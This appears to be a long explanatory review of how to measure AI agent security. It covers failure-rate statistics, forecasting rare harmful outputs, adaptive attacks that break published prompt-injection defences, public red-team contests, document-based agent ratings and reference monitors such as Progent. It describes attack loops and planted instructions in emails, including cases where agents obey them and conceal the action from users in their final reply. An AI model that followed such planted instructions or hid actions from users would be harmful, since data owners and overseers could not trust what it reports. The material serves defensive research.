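All these calculations assume independent sessions, but real sessions come in groups. One employee may send the agent nearly the same request every morning, and her hundredth clean session adds much less than her first. Kaur describes a standard correction for benchmark prompts that come from shared templates. With groups of m prompts and a correlation of ρ within each group, the effective number of tests is roughly

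n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

For groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. If the office agent's record came from 100 employees with 100 sessions each and the same correlation, the divisor would be 10.9. The 10,000 sessions would then count as about 920 independent ones, and the bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.03% to 0.33%. Kaur warns that the correction is an approximation, but ignoring the correlation always makes a clean record look better than it is.

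Attacks are probably even more clustered than requests. An attacker can send the same email to every mailbox in the company. If the filter stops the first copy, it will probably stop the rest, so 500 blocked copies provide little more evidence than one.

Clustering also makes quiet periods longer. Suppose attacks still make up one session in 5,000 but arrive in bursts of 20 copies, with one burst per 100,000 sessions on average. The chance that 10,000 sessions contain no attack is then about 90%, compared with 14% when attacks arrive one by one, so an agent that obeyed every planted instruction would usually have a clean record. Because the average share of attacks is the same in both cases, even a company that knows q exactly could badly overrate its record.

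Repeated runs raise the same problem. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for its 2023 model, Claude 2. Anthropic tested 328 prompts and found that four led to a response worse than a fixed refusal. But it had sampled five responses per prompt, and one of the four prompts disrupted the model about half the time. Four in 328 is a rate per prompt, and readers can't use the published numbers to work out the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

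### Forecasting from near misses

So far, every session has counted as either a pass or a failure. That wastes information, because an email that would make the agent leak the list one time in five usually counts as a pass, just like one that never would. If testers could measure how close each input came to causing a failure, they might predict rare failures without having seen any.

Jones, Tong and colleagues show how to do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model will show the unwanted behaviour in response. The most direct method is to send the same query many times and count how often the behaviour appears. When the behaviour is writing a specific sentence, one pass through the model is enough to calculate the probability of that sentence.

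The next step is to work out how high the worst elicitation probability will be among many more queries than anyone has tested. Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score:

score = −ln(−ln(elicitation probability))

The researchers take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. The points often lie close to a straight line, so the researchers extend the line to rarer queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives a reason to expect a straight line. For many distributions, the largest value in a big sample approximately follows the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is a straight line on such a plot.

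The line can forecast serious risk at a larger scale even when nothing went wrong in the test. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that among 1,000 test queries the worst one in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the worst one in a thousand has 10^−4. The exponent has gone from 6 to 4, a division by 1.5. On a straight line, each further tenfold increase in queries divides it by 1.5 again. The worst query in 10,000 would then have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%.

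To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used small samples of these queries to predict the highest elicitation probability in larger ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all sample sizes and four Claude models, which are now old, it was that close in 72% of cases. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

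These are good results for events that the test sample did not contain, but a forecast within a factor of ten can still be far from the true value. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so the forecasts outside the factor of ten must have been off by more than three powers of ten on average. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one exact sentence, although a model can word the same harmful information in many ways. A smaller experiment sampled responses and counted any that contained a key term. In 75% of cases, its forecasts were correct about when the worst query would work more than half the time.

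Small risks also add up over many queries. Using this method, Jones and colleagues found that someone who sends enough queries is almost certain to get the harmful output, even though no single query reliably produces it.

### Where the forecast stops working

Jones and colleagues state that the forecast depends on two conditions. The test queries must come from the same distribution as the later ones, and the people sending queries must not adapt them to the model. A company that tried to forecast attacks from its ordinary email would break the first condition. It could measure, for each email, the probability that the agent sends the customer list to an outside address. But the highest probabilities would come from clumsy or ambiguous requests by colleagues, and extrapolating from them might not predict how the agent would respond to an instruction planted by a stranger.

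Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) examine this problem in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. If later traffic contains a type of input that is too rare to appear in the test sample, the line describes only the common inputs and the forecast may be far too low. No forecasting method can solve this when a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones. They also tried the method on real chat prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

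In another experiment, they told a small model to keep a password secret and measured how likely various prompts were to extract it. When they based forecasts on only the mildest family of prompts and checked them against the other families, the average squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that the forecast becomes accurate. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60, even with the mismatched prompts. But the training needs samples of the rare prompts, so a company would have to collect or write attacks before using it.

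*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a more favourable test, in which forecasts of worst-case risk on unseen queries were reliable. The researchers took 309 harmful requests with 25 paraphrases each, and randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 queries to the test sample and the rest to the simulated deployment. Practically every request in the deployment set therefore also had a paraphrase in the test sample. The result confirms that the approach works when the first condition holds, but it can't show what happens with a new type of request.

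Other researchers have worked on measuring rare failures more efficiently. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers more precise estimates of individual elicitation probabilities, which could improve the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) approach rare events in stages rather than waiting for them. They keep the prompts that produced the worst behaviour in a random sample, generate similar prompts that do at least as badly, and repeat. They multiply the shares of prompts that pass each stage to get the probability of the final event. If one prompt in ten passes each time, an event reached after four stages has a probability of one in 10,000.

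Eshra and colleagues needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long responses. But their prompts come from a mathematical procedure that turns random numbers into text, and the estimates changed substantially with the procedure's settings. They say the estimates are for comparing models under controlled conditions, not for predicting how often a failure will occur in real use. In their view, automated attack methods find failures without showing how probable they are.

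An attacker who adapts violates the second condition. The forecast covers the worst of n queries drawn at random, but the stranger who rehearses on his own copy of the office agent searches for the worst query he can find. His tenth attempt may be more dangerous than anything in a million random emails, so no value of n makes the forecast apply to him. Jones and colleagues leave this case to later work, but they suggest that developers track the highest elicitation probability while a model is in use, to measure how close it is to failing. The company could learn from a sudden rise that the office agent's mail had changed, while the agent's record was still clean.

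## What happens when defences are attacked directly?

Before AI agents existed, researchers working on programs that label images studied attackers who search for the worst input. An adversarial example is an image altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the program mislabels it. The standard method uses the program's gradient, which shows how each small change to the image would affect the label. The attacker follows the gradient in small steps until the label changes.

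Many defences passed standard tests of this kind, but *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed why such results could mislead. Some defences only made the gradient useless as a guide. The harmful images still existed, and attackers who took the defence into account could find them another way. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) recounts how variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences from top conferences. Training a program on a fixed set of altered images did not make it robust either. It worked better to keep generating new attacks as the program learned, but only against attacks of the same sort.

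These failures fit a rule of cryptography from the 1880s that security should not depend on keeping the design secret. If the design of a company's office agent leaks, it is harder to replace than a password, which the company can change in a minute.

Nasr and colleagues argue that people who defend language models have forgotten this lesson. Most test a defence on a fixed list of known attacks, or run a generic attack program with little computation and without adapting it to the defence. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a similar gap in work on agents that browse the web. The developers of one defence for these agents did not consider attacks tailored to it.

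### Twelve defences under attack

Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The defences take four approaches:

- Prompting defences change the text around the task. Spotlighting marks the trusted parts, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds wording that a program has optimised to resist jailbreaks.
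- Training defences (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) teach the model from examples of attacks.
- Filters (Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor) classify text as safe or hostile.
- Secret checks rely on something the attacker doesn't know. Data Sentinel tests whether the model can still repeat a hidden key after reading the untrusted text. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, they probably came from a planted instruction.

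All the attacks repeat the same loop, in which the attacker proposes some inputs, scores how close each came to succeeding, and uses the best to write the next batch. Gradient methods work out which changes to the text should help. Reinforcement learning trains the attacking model on its results. In search methods, a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts. In the fourth kind of attack, people write the inputs, and over 500 took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, the researchers picked the methods they thought most likely to work.

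More than 90% of attacks succeeded against most of the defences, although the success rates originally reported for the majority were near zero. For MetaSecAlign, the rate rose from 2% with the fixed attacks in AgentDojo to 96% with attacks found by search. Attacks found by reinforcement learning succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO and in all cases against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker made the model perform a different task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. The human contestants succeeded in every challenge they were set.

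The next table shows AgentDojo results for two models. The fixed attack is a stock template, and the adaptive search could make up to 800 queries per case. The last column shows the share of harmless tasks the agent completed.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search | Harmless tasks done, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
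|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

PIGuard and GPT-5 Mini were the clearest exceptions. PIGuard kept the attack success rate between 49% and 71% on all four models tested, but with it in place Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of its harmless tasks. GPT-5 Mini resisted attacks better than the other models. Nasr and colleagues believe a bigger attack budget would break it too, but they did not test this. They also left out designs that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because their attacks would be bound to fail against such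 designs in most of the scenarios.

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, so a tester who used only that attack would have thought the model secure with or without a defence. The fixed attack was a little more informative on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where its success rate was 0% against PIGuard and MELON. These two defences also had the lowest attack success rates under adaptive search, but neither was safe, with rates of 71% for PIGuard and 89% for MELON.

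Nasr and colleagues warn that rates are not necessarily comparable across the 12 defences, because they tested each on the benchmark its developers had used. For example, the 98% for RPO comes from requests for harmful information, and the 71% for PIGuard comes from hijacked tool calls. Comparing the rows in the table is safer because they share a benchmark and a search method. However, the researchers had to exclude some tasks for the Protect AI Detector because it had mistaken the secret data for an attack and removed it.

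They also measured how much knowing a defence's design helps an attacker. On the model Llama 3.3 70B, the search beat MELON 76% of the time with no information about how MELON worked, and 95% of the time with full knowledge of the method. Keeping the design secret would therefore have stopped only a minority of attacks.

### How much fixed attacks overstate robustness

Earlier in 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues bypassed eight defences on two agents (*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*). They had full access to the models and used gradients to find strings of text that, when added to a planted instruction, made the agent more likely to obey it. Every defence then failed in more than half of the 100 test cases.

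Planted instructions without these strings succeeded only 9% of the time against the agent built on Llama 3 8B, even when it had no defence. The quality of the attack therefore mattered more than whether the agent had a defence. One filter flagged 61% of the original attacks on this agent but only 10% of the adapted ones.

Both models were small (7 and 8 billion parameters), and real attackers seldom have full access to a commercial model. Hofer and colleagues found that attacks optimised on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. An automated search that queried GPT-5 directly succeeded in about 5% of attempts. Zhan and colleagues' 50% figure therefore shows that those defences fail against a very well-equipped attacker, but it does not predict the rate for a frontier agent.

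The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks also varies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the best fixed attack with the best adaptive attack on each of several defences. On one small model, Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On another model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. A fixed test may therefore understate the danger by a factor of two or, as with MetaSecAlign, nearly fifty, and the fixed score alone doesn't show which.

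Some defences hold up under direct attack. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker made over 20,000 attacks against nine set-ups, revising its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked its secrets. A filter written in ordinary program code, which checked each reply before the user received it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

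Some developers have narrowed their claims. *RAISED* (2026) presents a training method for resisting prompt injection and claims robustness only against fixed attacks. Its developers also ran an adaptive attack program, but in most set-ups the program never had a success to learn from. They do not count this as evidence that the method is robust.

### Persistence and learning

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) separates the effect of making many attempts from that of learning from them. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios, such as a reviewer's assistant that reads a forged message in an author's reply, or a coding assistant whose context contains another user's password. In each scenario, one language model attacks another for up to 15 rounds. The attacker sees every earlier reply, while the defender starts afresh each round, as the office agent does when it opens a new email.

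The researchers ran 945 contests between Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with each model playing both attacker and defender. In the first round, the attacker succeeded in 0% of contests against Claude and GPT-5.4 and in 1% against Gemini. Over 15 rounds, the rates were 7.9% against Claude, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini. Jain and colleagues reported a slightly higher range, 8.3% to 19.0%, in their abstract for the ICML 2026 conference.

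Repeated attempts alone could explain much of this rise, since by the earlier formula a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 14% over 15 attempts. To control for this, Jain and colleagues gave all attackers 15 attempts on three scenarios but let only some see what had happened in earlier attempts. Those attackers won 13 of 36 contests, while the others won none. The samples are small, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance, so on these scenarios the attackers succeeded by learning from the replies.

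The researchers also saved 62 winning sequences of inputs and replayed them unchanged as a fixed attack set. A sequence worked again 67% of the time against the model it had originally succeeded against, and 12% of the time against the other two models. A tester who uses attacks developed on a different model may therefore get a misleadingly good score, even if every attack once worked.

As in CAISI's tests, results varied widely by task. In a larger follow-up with 60 contests per model, Claude gave away the other user's password in half of its contests and Gemini in 5%. Gemini accepted the forged message in 43%, while Claude never did. An attacker who knows which model is in use can choose the scenario it handles worse, but ordinary traffic may contain neither scenario.

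These scenarios are a limited test of agents because the defenders could only produce text, not call tools. A "success" may therefore be a forbidden code in a draft reply. The number of successes also depends on the scoring, rising from 108 to 152 under a broader criterion for leaked secrets.

### Public competitions

The largest human test took place in March and April 2025 on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan AI. The UK AI Security Institute and several developers sponsored it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the results. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built on 22 models, in 44 scenarios with simulated tools. In one scenario, the attacker had to make a medical assistant disclose another patient's records.

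More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, about 3.4% of the total. The average success rate per user session was 12.7%. It was 27.1% when attackers planted instructions in outside data and 5.7% when they addressed the agent directly as its user. The gap was wider for forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised purchase, at 36.8% against 4.2%. Testing the office agent only through its chat window would have missed planted instructions, to which such agents are more vulnerable.

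Every model failed on every type of behaviour the contestants tried to elicit. The organisers then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two that were not in the contest. Most models broke nearly all the policies within 10 to 100 queries. A fixed set of attacks can therefore be a hard test while the attacks are new, particularly if skilled people wrote them against similar systems.

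In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) optimised attacks on a stand-in agent and then ran them on real agent products in simulated workplaces. Claude Code, the most robust of these products, failed more than 25% of the time. Agents built with Google's development kit failed in 55.7% of cases when a third party planted the attack.

A second Gray Swan contest covered the 13 models mentioned earlier in connection with CAISI. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts, with rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In almost all the scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent carried it out and concealed it from the user in its final reply. In one scenario, the agent marked an urgent email about a contract deadline as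 read and left it out of a normal-looking summary.

### Stronger attackers and the newest models

By autumn 2026, the attacks from the human contest were too weak to test some models well. They succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, wanted to know whether this meant that prompt injection was solved.

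Sixteen attacking agents worked together in eight teams. They shared notes, could look up the best attempts so far, and could query the defender a total of 320 times per scenario. The attacker's goal was always a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's task, such as logging someone's pulse when the task was to book a chemistry lesson. A model might refuse a malicious goal simply because it is harmful, so using harmless goals isolates whether the model follows instructions in retrieved text.

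The table shows the share of 100 scenarios in which the defender resisted every attempt. The first three columns of results are for a limit of 150 queries, and the last is for all 320.

| Defender | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Argon, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 70% | 31% | 6% |
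| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 7% | 5% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model, resisted the weaker attackers in every scenario, so testers who had only those attackers would have found no failures. The strongest attacker beat the model in 34 of 100 scenarios.

These rates don't apply directly to Google's products, because the researchers had switched off the defences outside the model. They also ran a smaller test on AgentDojo with those defences on, a different attacking model and only 25 queries. In that test, Gemini 3.6 Flash failed in 6 of 80 scenarios, compared with 99 of 100 in the main experiment. The outer defences can't be credited with the whole difference, because other conditions changed too, but the gap shows how strongly the threat model affects the result.

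### From weak attacks to ordinary traffic

If a fixed attack set makes a defence look better than it is, ordinary traffic should do so even more, because it contains fewer attacks and most are probably weaker. This is an inference, because none of these experiments compared an agent's ordinary traffic with an adaptive attack on the same agent. They did test its main premise, that weaker attackers make a defence look stronger, and it held for nearly every defence and model. The exceptions were small. In one, Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted 79% of the time when Gemini 3.6 Flash attacked it and 82% when the slightly newer Gemini 3.7 Flash did.

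The office agent meets an attack in one session in 5,000, so even if it obeyed every planted instruction, attacks would make it fail in only 0.02% of its sessions. Any fixed set of attacks that succeeds more often than that, however crude, gives a higher failure rate than observing ordinary sessions would.

When a fixed set of attacks finds nothing, as with GPT-5 Mini, observing an agent's ordinary behaviour can be more informative. A popular agent may meet attackers more skilled than whoever wrote an old benchmark, and one confirmed theft of a customer list in its traffic would reveal more than a score of 0%.

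Traffic that looks clean is even less reassuring because attacks can succeed without showing. In the second contest, thousands of successful attacks left no sign in the agent's reply. As with the refund agent, a reviewer who read only the replies would have missed them.

The inference therefore holds for the claim that the office agent would withstand a determined attacker. It doesn't extend to mistakes on harmless requests, or to a forecast of next month's incidents if the same sorts of people keep sending the same sorts of email. Past traffic is a better guide for that forecast, and the 96% success rate of an adaptive search would greatly exaggerate the risk.

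### Would a real attacker try this hard?

Critics of adaptive testing can reasonably object that its attackers have advantages few real attackers have. Nasr and colleagues assume ample computing power because they want to know whether a defence can be broken, rather than how much effort it takes. Their search also received the filters' confidence scores. In the second contest, participants could read the conversation up to that point and knew the exact tool call they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often attacks happen.

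A defence that fails such a test can still prevent incidents. Suppose that in a year the office agent receives 100 crude planted instructions and one from a determined attacker, and that they succeed at the rates measured for Gemini 2.5 Pro with the fixed template and the adaptive search, respectively. The company should expect about 31 incidents without a defence and 0.7 with PIGuard, a reduction of 98%, even though 71% of adaptive attacks got past this filter. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks.

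Whether this is good enough depends on the harm each attack would do. If the crude attacks would only send nuisance emails and the determined attacker wants the customer list, the filter lowers the chance of the serious loss from 100% to 71%. It would also stop the agent from finishing about half of the harmless tasks it could otherwise complete.

Some weak defences make adaptive attackers succeed less often. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph to the defender's instructions, telling it to distrust later additions that contradict the main text. Successful attacks fell from 110 in 270 contests to 70. The paragraph stopped every attack in two scenarios that relied on false authority but did nothing to protect the other user's password.

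Filters had mixed results in the human contest of Nasr and colleagues. On one task, MELON reduced the share of successful submissions against a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%. On another, 23.8% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded with PromptGuard, compared with 9.3% without it. These comparisons are rough because contestants differed in skill and effort, but they are a reason to measure whether a filter helps.

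The objection also weakens if strong attacks become easy to carry out. In the experiments of Nasr and colleagues, the search typically needed 14 queries to find a working attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard, few enough for an ordinary criminal to run. In tests by Kurakin and colleagues, the strongest attacker was a general-purpose model, not one trained for the job. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several families of models, so even unskilled attackers could reuse them.

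## Can a defence be trusted if nobody has attacked it?

Most buyers of an office agent can't attack it themselves. They can read the vendor's security documents, check the logs from a trial period, or rely on an argument that the agent's design rules out certain attacks. Each of these sources can justify some confidence, but in very different claims.

### Ratings made from documents

The AI Risk Quadrant, a project led by the security company Adversa AI, rates AI agents on published evidence. Its press release, *AIRQ* (2026), credits contributors and reviewers from outside bodies such as OWASP and NIST. In June, Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026), in *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, rated 100 agents using vendors' documents, published research and public registers of software flaws. AI programs gather the evidence and calculate the scores, and people review flagged results and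 approve the final list. The project's home page, Adversa AI's *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, says the rating is not a penetration test or hands-on audit, although SecurityWeek described the agents as "tested".

Each agent receives three scores for its default settings:

- Attack surface (A), from 1 to 10, is how easily an attacker could compromise the agent.
- Blast radius (B), from 1 to 10, is how much damage a compromised agent could do.
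- Defence controls (D), from 0 to 15, is the sum of five scores of up to 3 each, for input filters, isolation, limits on actions, output filters and monitoring.

The scoring framework that Adversa AI publishes combines them into one number:

composite = B × (A·D/7 + 5)/(A + 5)

A higher composite is better. It is meant to express how much capability an organisation can safely adopt, so it rises with B. When D is 7, the fraction equals 1 and the composite equals B. A larger attack surface lowers the composite when D is below 7 and raises it when D is above 7.

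If an agent has A = 8, B = 6 and D = 4, its composite is 6 × (32/7 + 5)/13 = 4.42, which is medium risk under the framework. If D is 10 instead, the composite is 6 × (80/7 + 5)/13 = 7.58, which is minimal risk. The rater has run no attacks in either case, so the better rating is only as reliable as the evidence for the higher D.

The framework limits the score for each control according to that evidence:

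| Evidence for a control | Highest score | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly verifiable | 3 | Published tests, a registered flaw that bypasses the control, code that anyone can inspect |
| Vendor documented | 2 | Technical documentation from the vendor |
| Inferred | 1 | Reasoning from the agent's architecture |
| None | 0 | Nothing |

Adversa AI's *The AI risk quadrant for agents* (2026) says that a confident marketing page cannot pass for a tested control. Its tiers give few points for a bare claim. But five scores of 2 add up to 10, so by this table a vendor could move its agent from 4.42 to 7.58 by documenting its controls in detail. Another rule in the framework limits closed-source agents with strong but unverifiable controls to 1 per control, which would keep D at 5 or below. The same agent would therefore be above the line at 7 under the first rule and below it under the second.

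### How missing evidence counts

A control with no evidence scores 0 on the defence axis, so missing evidence counts against the vendor. It doesn't on the attack-surface axis, where raters give each of ten factors a base score from 0 to 4 and then add a penalty for published attacks on that particular agent. The penalty is 0.5 for an attack that someone has only described, 1 for one demonstrated in a laboratory, and up to 2 for a serious registered flaw or a real incident. An agent that nobody has studied gets no penalty, so two agents with the same weakness can have different attack-surface scores because researchers looked at only one of them.

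Neelou and colleagues recognise this problem and advise buyers to "read a clean record as unexamined, not safe", because the agents with the most known flaws are often the ones researchers have examined most. The formula can't reflect that advice, because it requires a number and an unexamined agent gets zero.

The formula also has a stranger consequence. Suppose researchers publish a serious exploit that works through the emails and files the agent reads. This factor has a weight of 14%, and if its base score is 3, the penalty lifts it to the maximum of 5. A then rises by 0.56, from 8 to 8.56. For the agent with D = 4, the composite falls from 4.42 to 4.38, as one would expect. For the agent with D = 10, it rises from 7.58 to 7.62. The slope of the composite with respect to A is

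5B(D/7 − 1)/(A + 5)²

which is positive whenever D is above 7. News of a working attack therefore improves the composite of a well-rated agent unless the rater lowers D as well. Taking a single point off D is enough to reverse the effect, because the composite then drops to 7.08.

Whether raters would take that point off depends on the control. The framework gives isolation a score of 1 if someone has demonstrated an escape, so an exploit of that kind should lower D. Its descriptions of input filters don't cover bypasses. A published bypass also counts as top-tier evidence, which raises the highest score a control may receive. The rise in the composite is small, and readers who look at A separately will see that it went up. Still, the composite alone isn't enough to decide which agent is harder to attack.

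Blast radius (B) causes a similar problem. An agent with no defences (D = 0) and A = 8 has a composite score of 1.15 if B is 3 and 3.46 if B is 9. Giving a defenceless agent more power to do damage therefore improves its rating on the framework's scale from critical risk to high risk.

### What documents can establish

Neelou and colleagues report that 83% of the defences claimed for the 100 agents are not publicly verifiable, meaning that public evidence supports only 17% of the defence points that raters awarded. The unverified defences may still work, and the verified ones may never have been attacked, because inspectable code and documented compliance with a standard also count as public evidence. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* reported the figure as a lack of "independent verification", which Neelou told the site means evidence from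 public sources rather than confidential vendor documents.

The evidence is also weakest for the defences the office agent needs most, the input and output filters that would stop the stranger's email from coming in or the customer list from going out. Adversa AI has high confidence in its scores for isolation and monitoring but low confidence in its filter scores, which raters often base on inference or on the vendor's word.

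Some of the report's figures sound like the results of attacks, but nobody attacked the agents for the rating. For example, the reported cut in "residual risk" from sandboxing, by a factor of about 2.6, is only a comparison of scores. A buyer can't conclude that sandboxing will reduce successful attacks by the same factor.

Documents are more useful for ruling an agent out. If the manual describes a setting that turns off all approval prompts, nobody has to attack the agent to find this out, and the framework caps its score for action limits at 1. Documents also show what an agent can reach. Based on their documents, 98 of the 100 agents had the combination that Willison describes as dangerous, which is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out.

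A description of a filter shows at most that the filter exists. Neelou and colleagues found that even well-resourced vendors ship guardrails that flag an attack without blocking it. They tell buyers to ask for the results of commissioned attacks, known as red-team results, and they plan to give more weight in later editions to evidence that a control blocks attacks.

### What a filter's log leaves out

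A company that already runs the office agent has better evidence than the manual. Suppose its mail filter blocked 80 planted instructions last month. This shows that the filter stops some real attacks, but the log doesn't include the attacks that the filter missed. It would look the same whether the filter caught 80% of 100 attacks or 10% of 800. A rise in the number blocked could also come from either a better filter or more attacks.

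Missed attacks are hard to find in the agent's other logs too. Neelou and colleagues point out that when an agent works under the user's own account, as many do, the audit log records every action as the user's, including those an attacker caused. They also estimate that 38% of the agents complete irreversible actions before any monitoring could react, so for those agents even a perfect log would only help investigators afterwards.

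With a second detector, the company can estimate the number it missed. Biologists use the same method to count fish: they mark the first catch, release it and see how many marked fish turn up in the second. Suppose a second detector, built differently, reads the same month of mail and flags 60 attacks, of which the first filter had also flagged 48. The first filter thus caught 48 of 60, or 80%, of the attacks found by other means. If it caught 80% of all attacks, its 80 blocks imply a total of

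80 × 60/48 = 100

Together the two detectors found 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 different attacks, so about eight got past both. With samples this small, the true number could be anywhere from zero to about 16 through chance alone.

The method requires both detectors to read all the mail. If the second sees only what the first let through, they can never flag the same attack, and the formula divides by zero. Someone also has to remove the false alarms. If each detector flagged ten harmless messages that the other passed, the formula would give 90 × 70/48, or about 131 attacks instead of 100.

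The most serious problem is the assumption that the detectors fail independently. Suppose the month's mail also contained 100 polite, plausible requests from impostors that neither detector could recognise as attacks. The counts would still be 80, 60 and 48, so the estimate would still be 100. But the real total would be 200, the number missed would be 108, and the first filter would have caught 40% of the attacks rather than the estimated 80%.

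A partial weakness distorts the estimate in a similar way. If each detector caught 10% of the impostors, independently of the other, the counts would be about 90, 70 and 49. The estimate would then be 129 attacks with 18 missed, when the detectors had actually missed 89. Anything that makes the same attacks hard for both detectors to catch lowers the estimate, which makes the company's defences look better than they are.

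Shared blind spots are likely, because developers often train detectors on similar collections of known attacks. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) ran three detectors on AgentDojo. All three missed many attacks and raised many false alarms, though they may do well on data like their training data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites a detector that separated attacks from harmless text perfectly on standard benchmarks but missed 69% of the attacks on another benchmark. A trivial change made to evade the detector raised the miss rate to 100%.

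The company could choose a second detector that works on different principles, such as one that examines tool calls instead of text. That makes a shared blind spot less likely, but the counts can't confirm that there is none. Checking for one requires sending the detectors attacks chosen independently of what either one flags, which is direct probing on a small scale. An attacker who rehearses against both detectors will look for emails that neither flags, so the estimate is least reliable for such attackers. The logs do support a minimum number of attacks and an estimate of the catch rate for the kinds of attack that at least one detector can see.

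### Rules outside the model

Some designs can support a claim about every possible attack, which documents and logs can't. One is the reference monitor, used in computer security since the 1970s. For an agent, it is a program outside the model that checks every tool call against fixed rules before the call takes effect. Narisetty and colleagues list the three classic requirements: the system must always invoke the monitor, attackers must be unable to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to verify.

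The rule against attachments to outside addresses is a simple example. The monitor receives only the agent's proposed call, including the recipient and attachment, and not the stranger's email. The rule therefore covers every wording of the email, including those no tester has thought of.

The program-code filter leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, which gives this reasoning some experimental support. But a single rule about attachments is of little use to an agent that needs to send files to customers, so researchers have built monitors whose rules depend on the task or the source of the data.

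### Progent

Progent's rules specify which tools an agent may call and with which arguments. For the employee's request, they might allow the agent to open unread mail, view the project schedule and send messages to members of her team. Progent blocks any call that matches no rule, so the agent couldn't open the customer list or write to the stranger.

Nobody could write such rules by hand for every request, so Shi and colleagues have a language model do it. The model writes the first set from the user's request and the list of tools, before it has seen any untrusted text. That set is often not enough, so the model can propose new rules after a tool returns its result. For example, if the employee asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list that a colleague emailed, the agent can't know which tools it needs until it has read the email.

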